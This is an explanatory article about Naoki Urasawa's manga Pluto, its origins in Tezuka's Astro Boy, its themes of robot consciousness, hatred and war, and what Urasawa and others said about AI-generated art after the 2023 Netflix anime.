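# Naoki Urasawa on Pluto, robots and artificial intelligence

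## Pluto, its source and the record of Urasawa's statements

Naoki Urasawa is a Japanese manga artist known for long suspense stories such as *Monster*, about a surgeon and a serial killer, and *20th Century Boys*. *Naoki Urasawa* (Cirone, 2019), an interview at his first North American exhibition, reports that his books had sold over 127 million copies in Japan. His best-known work about robots is *Pluto*, a murder mystery that he drew and co-wrote between 2003 and 2009. It retells one story from *Astro Boy*, the robot comic begun in 1952 by Osamu Tezuka, who is often called the "God of Manga" in Japan.

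### Tezuka's story

"The Greatest Robot on Earth" ran in the boys' magazine *Shonen* from June 1964 to January 1965 and is 178 pages long. In Eisenbeis's summary (*From Astro Boy to Pluto*, 2023), a deposed dictator has a robot called Pluto built to be the strongest in the world and sends it to destroy the seven robots currently considered the strongest. One of them is Atom, the boy robot known in English as Astro Boy. Atom becomes convinced that he can win only by increasing his power from 100,000 horsepower to a million. Professor Ochanomizu, the scientist who looks after him, keeps explaining that greatness comes in many forms, and in the end Atom's kindness saves the day.

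Pluto kills because his master orders it and his builder designed him to, not because he has a quarrel with his victims. Eisenbeis therefore calls him largely innocent and blames the man who controls him.

Others had reworked this material before Urasawa. The *Astro Boy* television series of 1963, 1980 and 2003 all adapted the story and changed it. The 1963 version dropped Atom's craving for strength. The 2003 version changed the story most. In it, Atom's creator, Dr. Tenma, builds Pluto as a rival for Atom, hoping that one of the two will become a king of the robots.

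### The premise of Pluto

*Pluto* keeps the killer and his seven targets but turns the superhero story into a crime drama. The central figure is now Gesicht, a German robot detective for Europol who had only a secondary part in Tezuka's version. The case begins with the destruction of Mont Blanc, a popular Swiss mountain guide robot, and the murder of Bernard Lanke, a human defender of the laws that protect robots. At both scenes, the killer has arranged objects around the victim's head to look like horns. The evidence points to a robot, which would make Lanke the first human killed by a robot in eight years.

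Gesicht learns that the killer is targeting all seven of the world's most advanced robots, himself included. The others are Atom, the wrestlers Brando and Hercules, the butler North No. 2, the pacifist Epsilon and Mont Blanc, who is already dead. A war links them to the human victims. According to the full synopsis in Burnham's reference entry *Pluto* (2021), Lanke and a second murdered man, who wrote the robot laws, had served on an inspection team sent to the kingdom of Persia to look for robots of mass destruction. The team found none, but the United States of Thracia invaded anyway. Six of the seven robots took some part in the war, Atom as a peace ambassador. Epsilon refused, and now runs a home for war orphans. Eisenbeis reads this as, among other things, a commentary on the war in Iraq. The dates fit that reading, since the first chapter appeared in September 2003, six months after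 the American-led invasion.

Robots legally have equal rights in this world. They marry, hold jobs and raise children. Descriptions of how well they get on with humans differ. When Netflix announced its animated version in 2023, it wrote of "complete harmony", but its later press text, *Emotionally Charged Trailer Offers a Thrilling Glimpse into the ‘PLUTO’ Anime Adaptation*, described "fragile harmony". SF Encyclopedia's *Pluto* describes humanity as largely accepting robots, "though not quite as equals". The plot supports the more cautious descriptions. A Tokyo police superintendent insults Atom for being a robot while Atom is helping with his investigation. A hate group called KR, which Urasawa and his co-author modelled on the Ku Klux Klan, assassinates the first robot judge.

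The killer also has a past, which he lacked in the 1964 story. His mind is that of Sahad, a peaceful robot who would otherwise have grown plants in Persia's deserts.

### How Urasawa came to draw it

In Tezuka's comic, Atom is born on April 7, 2003. As the date approached, Japanese publishers and Tezuka's company planned celebrations, and Urasawa was at first going to contribute something short. He then proposed that somebody else create a long, serious treatment of "The Greatest Robot on Earth", his favourite *Astro Boy* story. According to Dexerto's *Pluto creator opens up on “monumental” Astro Boy reboot*, which summarizes an interview he gave to Netflix, he asked whether any manga artist had the guts to remake it. Editors kept telling him to do it himself, and he kept declining because of the pressure. A conversation with an editor he had known for years, about giving Gesicht a story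 of his own, changed his mind. He later told the *Daily Yomiuri* newspaper that the idea had become "too good to let anybody else do".

Tezuka had died in 1989, so the decision lay with his son, the film director Macoto Tezka, and with Tezuka Productions. Tezka politely refused because a new *Astro Boy* series and other events were already under way, he did not want to seem to be cashing in on the anniversary, and he thought other artists could have their turn later. Urasawa asked for a meeting to show rough sketches and explain the story. They met on March 28, 2003, and Tezka agreed on the condition that Urasawa not imitate Tezuka. He also asked Urasawa to rethink the character designs, which, according to Dexerto, Urasawa had until then drawn the way Tezuka did.

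The accounts do not quite agree on how long this took. Loo (2009), in *Naoki Urasawa, Editor Discuss Latest Work, Billy Bat*, reports more than a year of negotiation over the rights, and according to Dexerto, Urasawa waited a whole year for an answer. Tezka dated the first approach to the winter of 2002. That fits the other accounts if he meant the beginning of the year, but if he meant December, the talks lasted only a few months.

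*Pluto* then ran in the magazine *Big Comic Original* from September 2003 to April 2009. The magazine came out twice a month, but *Pluto* appeared only once a month, because Urasawa had injured his shoulder and was not sure his body would hold up. The publisher, Shogakukan, collected the 65 chapters in eight volumes. (Eisenbeis counts 63, but the volumes' own tables of contents run to 65.)

### Whose views are in the story?

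*Pluto* can't easily be read as Urasawa's opinion of intelligent machines, partly because he did not write it alone. The seven robots, the killer and the outline of the plot come from Osamu Tezuka. Tezuka's son, Macoto Tezka, supervised the series, and Takashi Nagasaki, Urasawa's editor since his debut, co-wrote it.

*マンガ・コンテンツの商品開発*, Kawamata's Japanese case study from about 2008 of how Urasawa's manga are made, suggests that Nagasaki's contribution was large. Nagasaki defined an editor as a manga artist who does not draw and who shares responsibility for the work. For each episode the two men brought separate plot outlines and argued until they had a story. Urasawa spent about two days turning it into a storyboard and sent that to Nagasaki, who could still ask for corrections after inking had begun. In a 2007 television programme Urasawa compared having a partner like Nagasaki to having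 a compass. He added that when each insisted on his own road, they could look for another that satisfied both. Because they worked this way, nobody outside the partnership can tell which of them came up with a given line about robots.

The second obstacle is that Urasawa says he doesn't start from a message and build a story to deliver it. He said this in a 2006 magazine interview that Kawamata quotes, given while *Pluto* was running, and added that the characters decide what happens and the result surprises him too. He said much the same in London in Otaku News' *An Interview with Urasawa Naoki a Master of Manga* (2019): "I'm not trying to give an answer in the manga". He wants readers to ask themselves how it felt.

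Urasawa's own feelings do get into his fiction, but it takes a statement from him to know where, so a speech by Gesicht or Tenma is not by itself evidence of what he thinks. In the same London interview he also said, "I think what I want to say is all in the manga". In 2006 he insisted that his work needs a firm moral basis, however much irony he puts on top. He has also openly described at least one scene as personal. He told Cirone that when the attacks of September 11, 2001 happened, he had just delivered a chapter of *20th Century Boys* in which giant robots flatten the towers of Shinjuku. He could not bring himself to continue the scene, and instead spent most of a chapter on the hero singing a song, because he wanted the character to express what he himself felt.

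The animated version is further removed from Urasawa. Studio M2 made eight episodes of roughly an hour, each covering one volume, and Netflix released them all on October 26, 2023. Toshio Kawaguchi directed, and Heisuke Yamashita and Tatsurou Inamoto wrote the scripts. Urasawa is credited as "creative advisor", but it is unclear from that title how much he decided.

Remarks that other people made while promoting the series can also easily be mistaken for Urasawa's. The clearest case is an interview in Kotaku (2023) with the producer Masao Maruyama, who called AI convenient if people use it wisely but also felt a danger that it could come to dominate humans. Nothing in the interview attributes these views to Urasawa.

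### The record of what he said

Urasawa's own statements fall into four periods, and they differ a good deal in quality.

The first is the serialization. The collected volumes contain a conversation between Urasawa and Tezka about the legacy of *Astro Boy*, which is the best source for Urasawa's original intentions. The afterwords are less helpful because other people wrote them. Burnham lists Tezka for the second volume, the critic Fusanosuke Natsume for the third and Nagasaki for the last. Urasawa also gave many magazine and television interviews in these years. Those Kawamata draws on are mostly about his career and working habits, and the 2007 magazine interview in Kawamata's bibliography with *Pluto* in its title is with Nagasaki. Kawamata is more reliable for quotations, which have references, than for dates, since the chronology wrongly has *Pluto* ending in 2005. The *Daily Yomiuri*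 interviewed Urasawa and Nagasaki together in February 2009, two months before the final chapter. The occasion was their next manga, *Billy Bat*, but they also talked about *Pluto*, and Urasawa said what he thought Tezuka's story was about.

The record then has a gap of about ten years, until an exhibition of his drawings travelled to Los Angeles and London in 2019. Interviewers there mainly asked how he works. In All the Anime's *Naoki Urasawa*, for instance, he recalls how hard his publisher tried to stop *Monster*. When *Pluto* came up, it was discussed as a feat of adaptation. Cirone asked what he would tell a young artist who wanted to remake one of his works as he had remade Tezuka's. Urasawa laughed and answered "Don't do it!", then described pressure bad enough to damage one's health. Popverse quotes another remark from that year, about how dark Tezuka's stories really are. Neither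 Cirone nor Otaku News asked about artificial intelligence, and he did not raise it with them, so his silence on the subject in those two interviews is weak evidence of what he thought.

The third period is the release of the anime in 2023, when interviewers began to ask about AI. By June of that year, the official *Pluto* anime site had published the first part of a Japanese interview with him. It is the closest 2023 source to his own words, though its publishers were also promoting the series. The English sources are weaker. Dexerto retells the Netflix interview in the third person and confuses the manga with the anime, so Urasawa seems to describe how he came to work on a Netflix series. The article is adequate for the outline of events but not for his wording.

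Bleeding Cool's *Naoki Urusawa Talks Pluto, 20th Century Boys & Career at Lucca 2023* (2023), which misspells his name throughout, covers a press conference in Italy. An interpreter put his answers into Italian, and the site then had to revise an English transcript. In the resulting text, he appears to refer to a "1966 version" of the *Astro Boy* manga and a company called "Mamooshi Productions", presumably Mushi Production, the animation studio Tezuka founded. The English text on the Japanese news site Gigazine also needs care. It reads like a rough translation, so it is usable for the gist of an answer but a poor basis for any argument that depends on a particular word.

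Urasawa made his 2025 and 2026 remarks in different circumstances from those in which he and Nagasaki planned *Pluto*, when thinking machines were a premise borrowed from a 1960s children's comic. By 2026, the year of his manga about an age in which AI can do everything, image-generating software was in common use, so a question to him about AI could be about his own trade.

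## Robot minds and hatred in Pluto, and what Urasawa says the story means

### How a robot wakes up

Most robots in *Pluto* work as soon as they are built, but the most advanced minds can lie inert however well they are made. Awakening, the moment when such a mind becomes conscious, happens twice in the story, and both times it requires a strong emotion from outside.

The first case is a robot that Atom's creator, Tenma, built before the war with Abullah, the head of Persia's science ministry. They were trying to make a perfect artificial intelligence, and in the manga, according to Burnham, they programmed it with records of all six billion people on Earth. (In the anime, the number is 9.9 billion.) According to SF Encyclopedia, the robot never woke up because it could not choose among all these personalities.

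The robot lacked a bias. The Japanese title of the chapter about this is closer to "Six Billion Biases" than to the English edition's "Six Billion Personalities". The bias came from Abullah. The war killed his family and then him, and the hatred he felt as he died brought the robot to consciousness. The Comics Journal's *Pluto and Doubling* adds that Tenma had put a chip with Abullah's memories into the robot, which would explain why it woke up believing that it was Abullah. It thinks it is a man who survived with a mostly mechanical body, and even sensors identify it as human. This robot creates Pluto for revenge.

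The second case is Atom, whom Pluto defeats in the fourth volume. His body is intact, but Professor Ochanomizu cannot revive him. Tenma says that only an emotional bias such as hatred or anger can wake him. After Gesicht's death, his widow Helena gives Tenma his memory chip, and Tenma uses the hatred stored on it to wake Atom. At first Tenma seems to have made another Abullah. Atom scrawls the formula for a doomsday bomb all over his room, and Ochanomizu fears he has gone mad. Then Atom finds a snail and puts it somewhere safe, as he did when Gesicht first met him, and the professor sees that he is all right.

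The two turn out so differently because of what Abullah and Gesicht felt when they died. Abullah died hating. Gesicht had hated too, but by the time he died he believed that "nothing comes of hatred", and Atom receives that belief along with everything else on the chip. So in this story a violent emotion can start a mind without determining what sort of person it becomes.

The theory is Tenma's, and the story does not fully support it. The review blog Comic Pusher (2013) suggests that his grief and anger may have influenced it, since he built Atom to replace his dead son. Other robots acquire feelings with no such shock. In the first chapter, Gesicht tells a police robot's wife that her husband is dead. Her metal face cannot move, but she is plainly grieving, and she refuses his offer to erase some of her memories. North No. 2, built for combat, learns to make music. Tenma himself explains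 cases like these differently, saying that "what starts as imitation soon becomes real" (quoted in ArtReview's *Robot Rights and Android Dreams*).

The wrestler Hercules falls somewhere in between. According to Baba (2007), an essay in the magazine *Japan Spotlight*, he learned what it is to intend to kill when he saw mountains of robot corpses in the war. Recognizing this intent in himself made him feel so much sympathy for others that he could no longer destroy his opponents. He asks Gesicht whether they are evolving.

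### Two robots that killed

Cinema Daily US quotes Article 13 of the story's robot laws as "A robot shall not be able to hurt or kill humans." Under this wording, robots are unable to kill humans rather than forbidden to. A robot that kills a human is therefore worse than a criminal, because it has done something everyone assumed was impossible.

Gesicht is one, although he doesn't know it for much of the story. He and Helena had adopted a robot child that he rescued from a dump. A criminal kidnapped and killed the child, and Gesicht met the man moments after hearing the news and killed him. Europol had a "huge investment" in its detective, so it deleted the memory and gave the couple a false one of a stay in Spain. But Gesicht has nightmares, and when he tries to book a holiday in Japan, a travel agency's computer shows that he had arranged one two years earlier. The couple then become suspicious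 of their photographs from Spain because, as Baba points out, the pictures are unnecessarily specific.

A scientist who checks Gesicht's mind tells him that humans forget bitter memories because they could not live otherwise, but a robot's memories stay clear until somebody erases them. Time won't dull a robot's anger, so Gesicht has to stop hating while still remembering everything. He manages to, and when Europol orders him to destroy Pluto, whom he has already subdued, he refuses because he knows that the gentle Sahad is inside. He resigns and plans to take the holiday at last. Soon afterwards, a robot child sent by Abullah kills him.

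Brau 1589 killed a human eight years before the story begins and has been in a prison for artificial intelligences ever since. Investigators examined his mind and found no defect, which rules out a malfunction, and unlike Gesicht he has no murdered child to explain what he did. Atom wonders whether this is what being human means. In the anime, Tenma likewise defines the perfect brain as one "capable of error". SF Encyclopedia compares Tenma's argument to a remark in the earlier *Astro Boy* television series of the 1960s that Atom cannot count as human because he is incapable of evil.

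The ending depends on whether Atom and Pluto go on hating. Abullah has moved his mind into Bora, a giant robot with an antiproton bomb, and plans to set off the magma under Thracia and wipe out humanity. Atom and Pluto fight, make peace and go down together to stop him. Pluto throws Atom clear and freezes the eruption, and dies doing so. Before the anime's release, Netflix advertised this as a question of whether Gesicht and Atom could "break the cycle of hate".

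In *Pluto*, a robot can give up hatred, but giving it up doesn't protect anyone. Epsilon hesitates when Pluto begs to be killed, and Pluto destroys him. Gesicht spares Pluto and dies too. Comic Pusher observes that even Pluto's final act comes partly from his resentment of Abullah.

### What Urasawa has said about its meaning

Urasawa gave his plainest account of the story's meaning to the *Daily Yomiuri* in February 2009. He recalled reading "The Greatest Robot on Earth" when he was about four. He said it was about "the emptiness of war" rather than a good robot beating bad ones, and he felt that someone had told him a very deep story meant for adults. He thought everyone who read it had felt the same, and that Tezuka never really meant it for children.

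Urasawa was describing a reaction more than forty years old, and he had reason to distrust the memory. When he reread the story before starting *Pluto*, some scenes seemed to be missing or different, and he realized that he had made up his own version. His co-author, Nagasaki, also remembers the original's purpose differently. *Jason Thompson's House of 1000 Manga* (Thompson, 2012) summarizes a postscript to the last volume in which Nagasaki wrote that Tezuka was trying to put more fighting into *Astro Boy* to compete with battle manga. The two accounts can both be right, since Tezuka may have wanted more fights, and a four-year-old who watched one likeable robot after another die in them may well have come away thinking that war was empty.

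In 2019, at the Los Angeles exhibition, an interviewer asked Urasawa about Tezuka's reputation as a children's author. Urasawa said it was a misconception that Tezuka's work is light-hearted. According to Popverse's *Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy is much darker and "deeper"*, he called the stories "very, very dark" and said that television had made them seem wholesome, and that anyone who adapts them properly will naturally end up with a dark story.

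Good evidence supports part of this. According to Uncanny Magazine's *Censorship and Genre Fiction*, censorship at the time made it nearly impossible to write about the war or racism, but Tezuka had Astro Boy fight a genocidal dictator called Hitlini and learn about hate groups from American civil rights activists. In a 1967 story that Thompson recounts, Astro Boy sacrifices himself to protect Vietnamese villagers from American bombers.

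But "dark" describes only part of Tezuka's tone. Holbo (2010), in *Urasawa's Pluto*, calls the original of this story "typically silly and fun, yet earnest". The critic Gorot Yamada, in an essay printed in the sixth volume of *Pluto*, found Urasawa's version considerably less cruel and erotic than *Astro Boy* and thought this might be a minor weakness. Urasawa therefore understates his own part when he claims that a faithful adaptation will come out dark, because he kept the grief and took out most of the silliness.

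His 2023 statement for Netflix is much vaguer. He hoped that "now more than ever" Tezuka's message would reach the world, but he did not say what the message was or why it had become more urgent. In the same announcement, Nagasaki said more specifically that *Pluto* is not merely anti-war, because it shows suffering on both sides, and that peace is still the only answer left. This matches the ending more closely than anything else either of them has said. In an interview Netflix released that December, quoted in Cartoon Brew's *M2 Founder Masao Maruyama On His Studio’s ‘Pluto’ Adaptation*, Urasawa talked about passing the baton to the next generation and getting people to read Tezuka.

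Urasawa doesn't mention hatred in any of these statements, or explain why a robot would need it to wake up. No public statement by him has come to light on whether a real machine could feel or be conscious. The 2009 newspaper interview, Bleeding Cool's report from Lucca and Dexerto's summary of the Netflix interview contain nothing on the subject. He did say in 2023 that real AI had made the drama more plausible, but that is a weaker claim than saying machines will have feelings. He may still have discussed the question in a Japanese interview while Pluto was being serialized.

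### Is it about the Iraq War?

Thompson says *Pluto* "might all be about the Iraq War", and the failed inspection and invasion of Persia support that reading. Comic Pusher's *An Exploration and Analysis of Humanity, Subjective Reality, and War* (2013) adds that the story uses real names for countries in Europe and around the Pacific but disguises America and Iraq. It also notes that Atom calls the war a quagmire, a common description of the American occupation of Iraq.

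The parallel is not exact, because Persia really did have a huge robot army, which the Thracian president finally admits was his reason for invading. Persia's king had been attacking his neighbours, and its scientists built the kind of robot that Thracia had accused them of building. Comic Pusher sets out all these complications but still reads the war as a plain attack on American policy. Thompson thinks the parallels are shallow and that Tezuka, who named the Americans outright in his Vietnam story, was more daring than Urasawa.

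Thompson puts the start of *Pluto* just before the invasion of Iraq, but the invasion came first. Even so, Urasawa had already approached Tezka about the story in 2002, so the war cannot be why he chose it. It can explain what he and Nagasaki added. The deposed dictator was already in Tezuka's version, but the false accusation, the inspectors and the dead Persian children are new.

Some critics go further and attribute anger to Urasawa himself. The Comics Journal describes him as "pissed about US imperialism", and Comic Pusher calls his anger "white-hot". They infer this from the fiction. They may be right, as the attacks of September 11 had already changed a chapter of his *20th Century Boys*. But his phrase about the emptiness of war referred to a comic from 1964 and doesn't single out an American war. Nagasaki's "suffering on both sides" also doesn't fit well with an indictment of only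 one side. The safest conclusion is that the two men used Iraq as material for a story about war in general. *Future narratives and reiterations of trauma* (Richetto, 2024) takes a similarly broad view, considering both Tezuka's story and *Pluto* as possible ways for a culture to work through the trauma of war.

### Is it a case for robot rights?

ArtReview calls *Pluto* a parable of robot rights, and much in the story supports that reading. Someone throws the body of a police robot killed on duty into the trash. When Gesicht finds his future child alive in the dump, a human recycler sees only scrap to sell. A review in The Conversation describes the robots as second-class citizens whose emotional intelligence humans play down, and argues that the robots develop sentience through everyday experience.

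*Pluto* contains little argument about robot rights. Robots already have rights when the story opens, and Comic Pusher, a great admirer of the series, says the rights movement is only "touched on lightly". When Urasawa discussed the story's meaning in 2009, 2019 and 2023, he did not address the legal or moral status of machines.

Baba argues that Urasawa shows suffering from the point of view of machines that have become human by acquiring emotions, so that readers stop sorting the characters into humans and machines. In Baba's view, this goes beyond making robots resemble people to win sympathy. Baba's argument is convincing as an account of how the manga affects its readers, but it isn't evidence about real machines, because an artist can give a robot grief simply by drawing it that way.

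In *Macchine empatiche?*, an Italian review of the anime, Avellino (2023) attacks the story's premise. He starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that a machine gets its purpose from outside, while a living thing has its own interest in staying alive. The story assumes that people could build that interest into a machine. Avellino asks why anyone would want to, since a full copy of humanity would include its wars. He also worries that such stories distract viewers from the present, in which systems like ChatGPT are commercial products, not a new species. The objection is fair if *Pluto* is a forecast, but much weaker if the robots stand for people.

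### A forecast about machines, or a way to write about people?

The robots' hatred comes almost entirely from humans. The mind that would not wake contains the records of six billion people, and a dying man's rage wakes it. Gesicht commits his crime as a bereaved father. The hate group KR is modeled on the Ku Klux Klan. Avellino compares the first killing by a robot to Cain's killing of Abel. Tezuka had also used robots to write about human racism and war, and Urasawa presents himself as carrying on Tezuka's work.

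Urasawa's other remarks from February 2009 also suggest that he was thinking about human history while finishing *Pluto*. Talking to the *Daily Yomiuri* about his next manga, *Billy Bat*, he complained that many young Japanese do not know whom their country fought in the Second World War. He hoped to draw attention to the period and to how society became what it is.

Baba makes the best case for reading Pluto as a forecast. He saw its robot soldiers as a picture of wars to come and pointed out that the United States was already developing autonomous ones. He also reported that, according to the latest robotics, machines need to feel pain to recognize danger and avoid destroying themselves. But a signal that warns a robot of danger is very different from hatred, and Baba too ends by suggesting that robots may be a mirror of ourselves.

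On this evidence, the hatred in *Pluto* is much more likely to be about people, though Urasawa may also have meant it as a prediction. The development of real machines wouldn't show whether he did, because a sincere prediction can turn out wrong. The evidence would have to come from the authors. It would help if Urasawa said directly whether he thinks a machine could hate. The plot outlines that he and Nagasaki each brought to their meetings would also help, if any survive for the chapters about Tenma's sleeping robot. Notes on how artificial minds might work would suggest that he meant a prediction, while notes on grief, revenge or the war would count against it.

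## What Urasawa said about AI when the anime was released in 2023

On October 26, 2023, the day Netflix released the anime, the Japanese news site Gigazine published an interview in which Urasawa talked about AI. He spoke partly as the co-author of a story about robots, but his most personal remarks were about drawing.

There is no other known 2023 interview in which he discussed AI. Bleeding Cool records no question about it at the press conference in Lucca, where the moderator asked what he drew as a child and later questions were about the film directors he liked and the origins of *20th Century Boys* and *Asadora!*. The parts of his Netflix interview that Dexerto and Cartoon Brew report are about how *Pluto* and the anime were made. His known views on AI from that year therefore come from one conversation, and the English version of it is rough.

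### The line of determination

Urasawa told Gigazine that he has been pursuing a good line since he was a child. According to Dexerto, as a small boy he copied the illustrations in Tezuka's comics and Tezuka's autograph.

Lines matter more in manga than in most kinds of picture, because most pages are black ink on white paper. The artist usually sketches in pencil and then goes over it in pen. A flexible nib makes a thicker or thinner line depending on how hard and how fast the hand moves, so a hesitation can leave a visible wobble. On a tablet, the artist can undo and redraw a bad line as often as necessary.

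Urasawa thinks being able to undo a line changes what the artist is doing, because an artist who puts ink on paper has to commit to a line before drawing it. His term for the inked line is translated as "line of determination".

The contrast is less absolute than it sounds. Manga artists can cover mistakes with white paint, and Nagasaki could ask for corrections to *Pluto* after the inking had started. An artist with a tablet also has to decide on a line eventually, when choosing which attempt to keep. The real difference is that a slip of the pen can waste an hour's work, while a slip on a tablet wastes a second. It is reasonable to think that people draw differently as a result, but Urasawa's account of how drawing feels doesn't show whether a reader could tell from the printed page.

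### The AI picture he admired

Urasawa said he had been rather negative about AI until he looked at an AI-generated picture and caught himself thinking that one of its lines was good, which chilled him.

Urasawa had spent his life learning to recognize a good line, and that training led him to approve of one generated by AI. A bad picture would have been much easier for him to accept, because it would have confirmed his low opinion of AI and let him go on trusting his eye to tell human work from a machine's.

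It also separated how a line looks from what the artist did to make it, two things his account of drawing keeps together. Image generators of the time, such as Stable Diffusion, typically began with random noise and adjusted the whole picture in many small steps until it matched a written request. The picture he saw looked good to him, but if it came from a program of this kind, no pen had drawn its lines and there was no moment when anyone committed to them. A tablet removes some of the risk of drawing, but the artist still has to make each stroke.

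The episode is evidence that an AI-generated picture can meet a demanding professional's standard, at least in one respect and on one occasion. A proper test would have shown Urasawa many lines, some generated and some drawn by hand, without telling him which were which. Still, his admission deserves some weight, because it went against his inclination and he had no obvious reason to be generous to AI.

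It is much weaker evidence about creativity, which usually means making something new as well as something good. These programs learn from enormous numbers of existing pictures, many by human artists, but that doesn't necessarily mean Urasawa was only admiring those artists indirectly, as a sceptic could say. He learned by copying too, and nobody credits Tezuka with every good line in *Monster*. What Urasawa did later is a more telling comparison, because Tezka told him not to imitate Tezuka and he had to find his own way of drawing characters that every Japanese reader knew. One good line doesn't show that a program could do that, or that it could tell a good line from a bad one for reasons of its own.

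Another manga artist, Morita, sees a different limit to AI. In *Drawing the Future*, a Nippon.com article, Morita describes trying AI in many ways and finding it fascinating but, at least for now, more limited than expected. Morita considers the technical quality of AI images extremely high, but thinks technique may not be enough to move people. In Morita's view, working by hand or with AI is only a question of method. The purpose of a work matters more, and it takes people to create one. Morita also enjoys works in which the artist's presence comes through.

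Urasawa's experience doesn't weaken the argument about purpose, because a good line can serve no purpose at all. But the argument doesn't rule out AI art, since the person who types the request may have a purpose. The remark about presence is harder to reconcile with his experience. If a line that nobody drew can look as good to him as a determined one, readers who sense an artist behind a page may sometimes be wrong.

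After this, Urasawa could no longer base his objection to AI pictures on their looking bad. He later said on television, in remarks quoted by Popverse, that artists who hand their drawing over to AI give away the fun. That objection would apply however well AI learned to draw.

### The speed of AI and a joke about pride

Urasawa also told Gigazine that he was struck by the speed of AI progress, and that it made the drama of *Pluto* seem plausible. The image generators and chatbots that became popular in 2022, about a year before he spoke, help explain his reaction, since the public had nothing like them when the manga ended in 2009.

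AI has continued to improve quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Those tasks are mostly software, so progress in drawing may have been different. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Drawing is one such task, because a program can't check whether a line is good the way it can check a sum.

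His remark about plausibility seems to be about the audience. Someone who has chatted with a computer program will more readily accept a robot detective.

He then joked that pride had kept a drawing AI out of the story. *Pluto* has no general rule against robots in the arts, since North No. 2 learns to make music, so the joke is that Urasawa protected his own trade. It is not a reliable record of how he and Nagasaki planned the manga, because manga artists had little cause to worry about competition from software in 2003, and he made the joke twenty years later, when they did. But it reflects the same unease as the story about the line.

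### Maruyama's worry

The anime's producer, Masao Maruyama, had spoken about AI that summer at Anime Expo, a convention in Los Angeles. He made stronger claims than Urasawa about how well the story had predicted the present. He called Tezuka and Urasawa visionaries and told Kotaku that "the times have finally caught up with them". In Asia Blooming's *Veteran Producer Masao Maruyama Talks About Spending 10 Years on ‘Pluto’ Anime* (2023), he said that the things they wrote about are "what we see now".

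This is too generous, because people in 2023 had chatbots and image generators but not robots that married, adopted children or investigated murders. Maruyama was also promoting a series, and a series benefits from being timely. Urasawa had the same reason to call *Pluto* plausible. His confession about the AI picture is more informative, since admitting that his own taste frightened him would not help sell an anime.

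Maruyama was both more hopeful and more alarmed about AI than Urasawa. He expected it to be very convenient if people used it wisely, but feared that humans could be "taken over or be dominated by artificial intelligence".

Kotaku had asked him a narrower question, about the rise of AI in anime. Its article mentions the horror manga artist Junji Ito, who was worried about AI copying his style, and Samuel Deats, a director of the animated series *Castlevania*. Deats had called the studio Corridor Digital "lazy thieves" for feeding art from the film *Vampire Hunter D: Bloodlust* into Stable Diffusion to make its own anime. Maruyama had helped to found Madhouse, the studio that made the film, but it isn't clear whether the interviewer brought up the case with him. His published answer is about humanity and doesn't mention artists, styles or theft.

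The two men's jobs may explain some of the difference. Maruyama had to get eight very long episodes made, and he told Netflix, Cartoon Brew's source, that the volume had once made the project impossible for Japanese studios. A producer in that position has good reason to find a labour-saving tool convenient, although Maruyama did not say what work he would use it for.

Urasawa seems to have thought of labour differently. Maruyama said at Anime Expo that Urasawa had told the animators that making *Pluto* had at times felt like dying, and that they should experience the same thing. Asia Blooming reports that Maruyama chuckled as he recalled this, so it was at least partly a joke. Urasawa also did not insist on using only pen and paper. When Maruyama doubted whether the manga was worth animating, Urasawa argued that animation could add landscapes, movement, voices and music, and left Maruyama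 free to use them as long as he honoured the original story.

Maruyama's fear is about power and the future, and wise use of AI might prevent the outcome he feared. Urasawa was describing something that had already happened to him. He had looked at a picture and liked a line in it. No machine was out of control and nobody had misused one, so wiser use of AI would not have helped.

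## Should manga artists use AI? Urasawa's answer and a rival one

### Giving away the fun

Urasawa made his plainest statement about artists and AI in a television interview, quoted in English in Popverse's *Naoki Urasawa’s new manga asks what creativity means*. "We originally wanted to do the tasks AI is doing for us now," he said, so in his view artists who pass those tasks to AI are giving away the fun. He said he enjoys every stage of making a picture, including colouring and shading, and would have no fun if AI took over all of it.

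Popverse describes the source only as "a TV interview", so the programme, the date and the interviewer's question are unknown. Urasawa said it no later than the summer of 2026, when Popverse quoted him, and probably after image generators became popular in 2022. He could have said it before or after his 2023 conversation with Gigazine.

Urasawa's argument depends on his view that people draw for the pleasure of drawing. A washing machine helps because people want clean clothes and merely put up with the washing, but a lift to the top of a hill is no use to someone who climbs for pleasure.

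Other well-known Japanese creators have said similar things. In Nwaenie's *’It’s Like a Heartless Monster’*, the anime director Shinichiro Watanabe said that people went into anime because they wanted to draw, create stories and make good works. He asked whether a work made entirely by AI would mean anything, "no matter how advanced the work is". The game designer Hideo Kojima grants that AI is efficient but thinks it lacks what makes creating fun, according to *Hideo Kojima says AI lacks what makes the creative process fun* (Đorđe P, 2026).

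One objection is that Urasawa already shares the work with other people, since he has two assistants and Nagasaki co-wrote *Pluto*. One possible reply is that when an assistant draws a background, a person still gets to enjoy drawing it. Another is that Urasawa was objecting to AI taking over "all the work", which his assistants don't do. But the second reply makes his argument much narrower, because it would then be a reason not to have AI draw a whole page but little reason not to have it draw the bricks in a wall.

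"Fun" is also a surprising word from Urasawa, who reportedly told the anime's staff that making *Pluto* had at times felt like dying. He may mean that the work is more absorbing than pleasant. Or he may have enjoyed the drawing but found the deadlines awful, in which case a tool that saved time could protect the part he likes.

### Arguments he has not made

Most objections to AI in manga are different. Rosman (2025), in *AI speeds up the creation of new manga art, but threatens creativity*, reports that traditional artists in Japan think AI lacks the "soul" and cultural nuance of manga, which is an objection about quality. Rosman also mentions copyright, which concerns whose pictures a company may use to train its software. A third worry is that artists and assistants will lose their jobs.

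Urasawa made none of these arguments in his television remark. He has come closest to the one about quality, but he told Gigazine that he found an AI-generated line good, which weighs against that argument. He is not known to have commented on AI and copyright, or on AI and jobs.

Urasawa has worried about how an earlier technology, digital manga, affected artists' livelihoods. In an interview with the Japanese site Mantan Web, summarized in Anime Hunch's *The Manga World Is In A Transitional Period, Says Monster Creator Urasawa*, he said that the move from paper to digital was a blow to many artists, himself included, that they were not ready for it, and that some were wondering whether to retire. He was talking about digital drawing and reading, so it would be a mistake to quote him as if he had meant AI.

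Urasawa's objection could outlast the others. Artists who object on copyright grounds might accept software trained only on licensed pictures, and the complaint that AI manga lacks soul would weaken if AI manga became moving. Neither change would give Urasawa a reason to stop doing his own shading.

### The Last Manga Classroom

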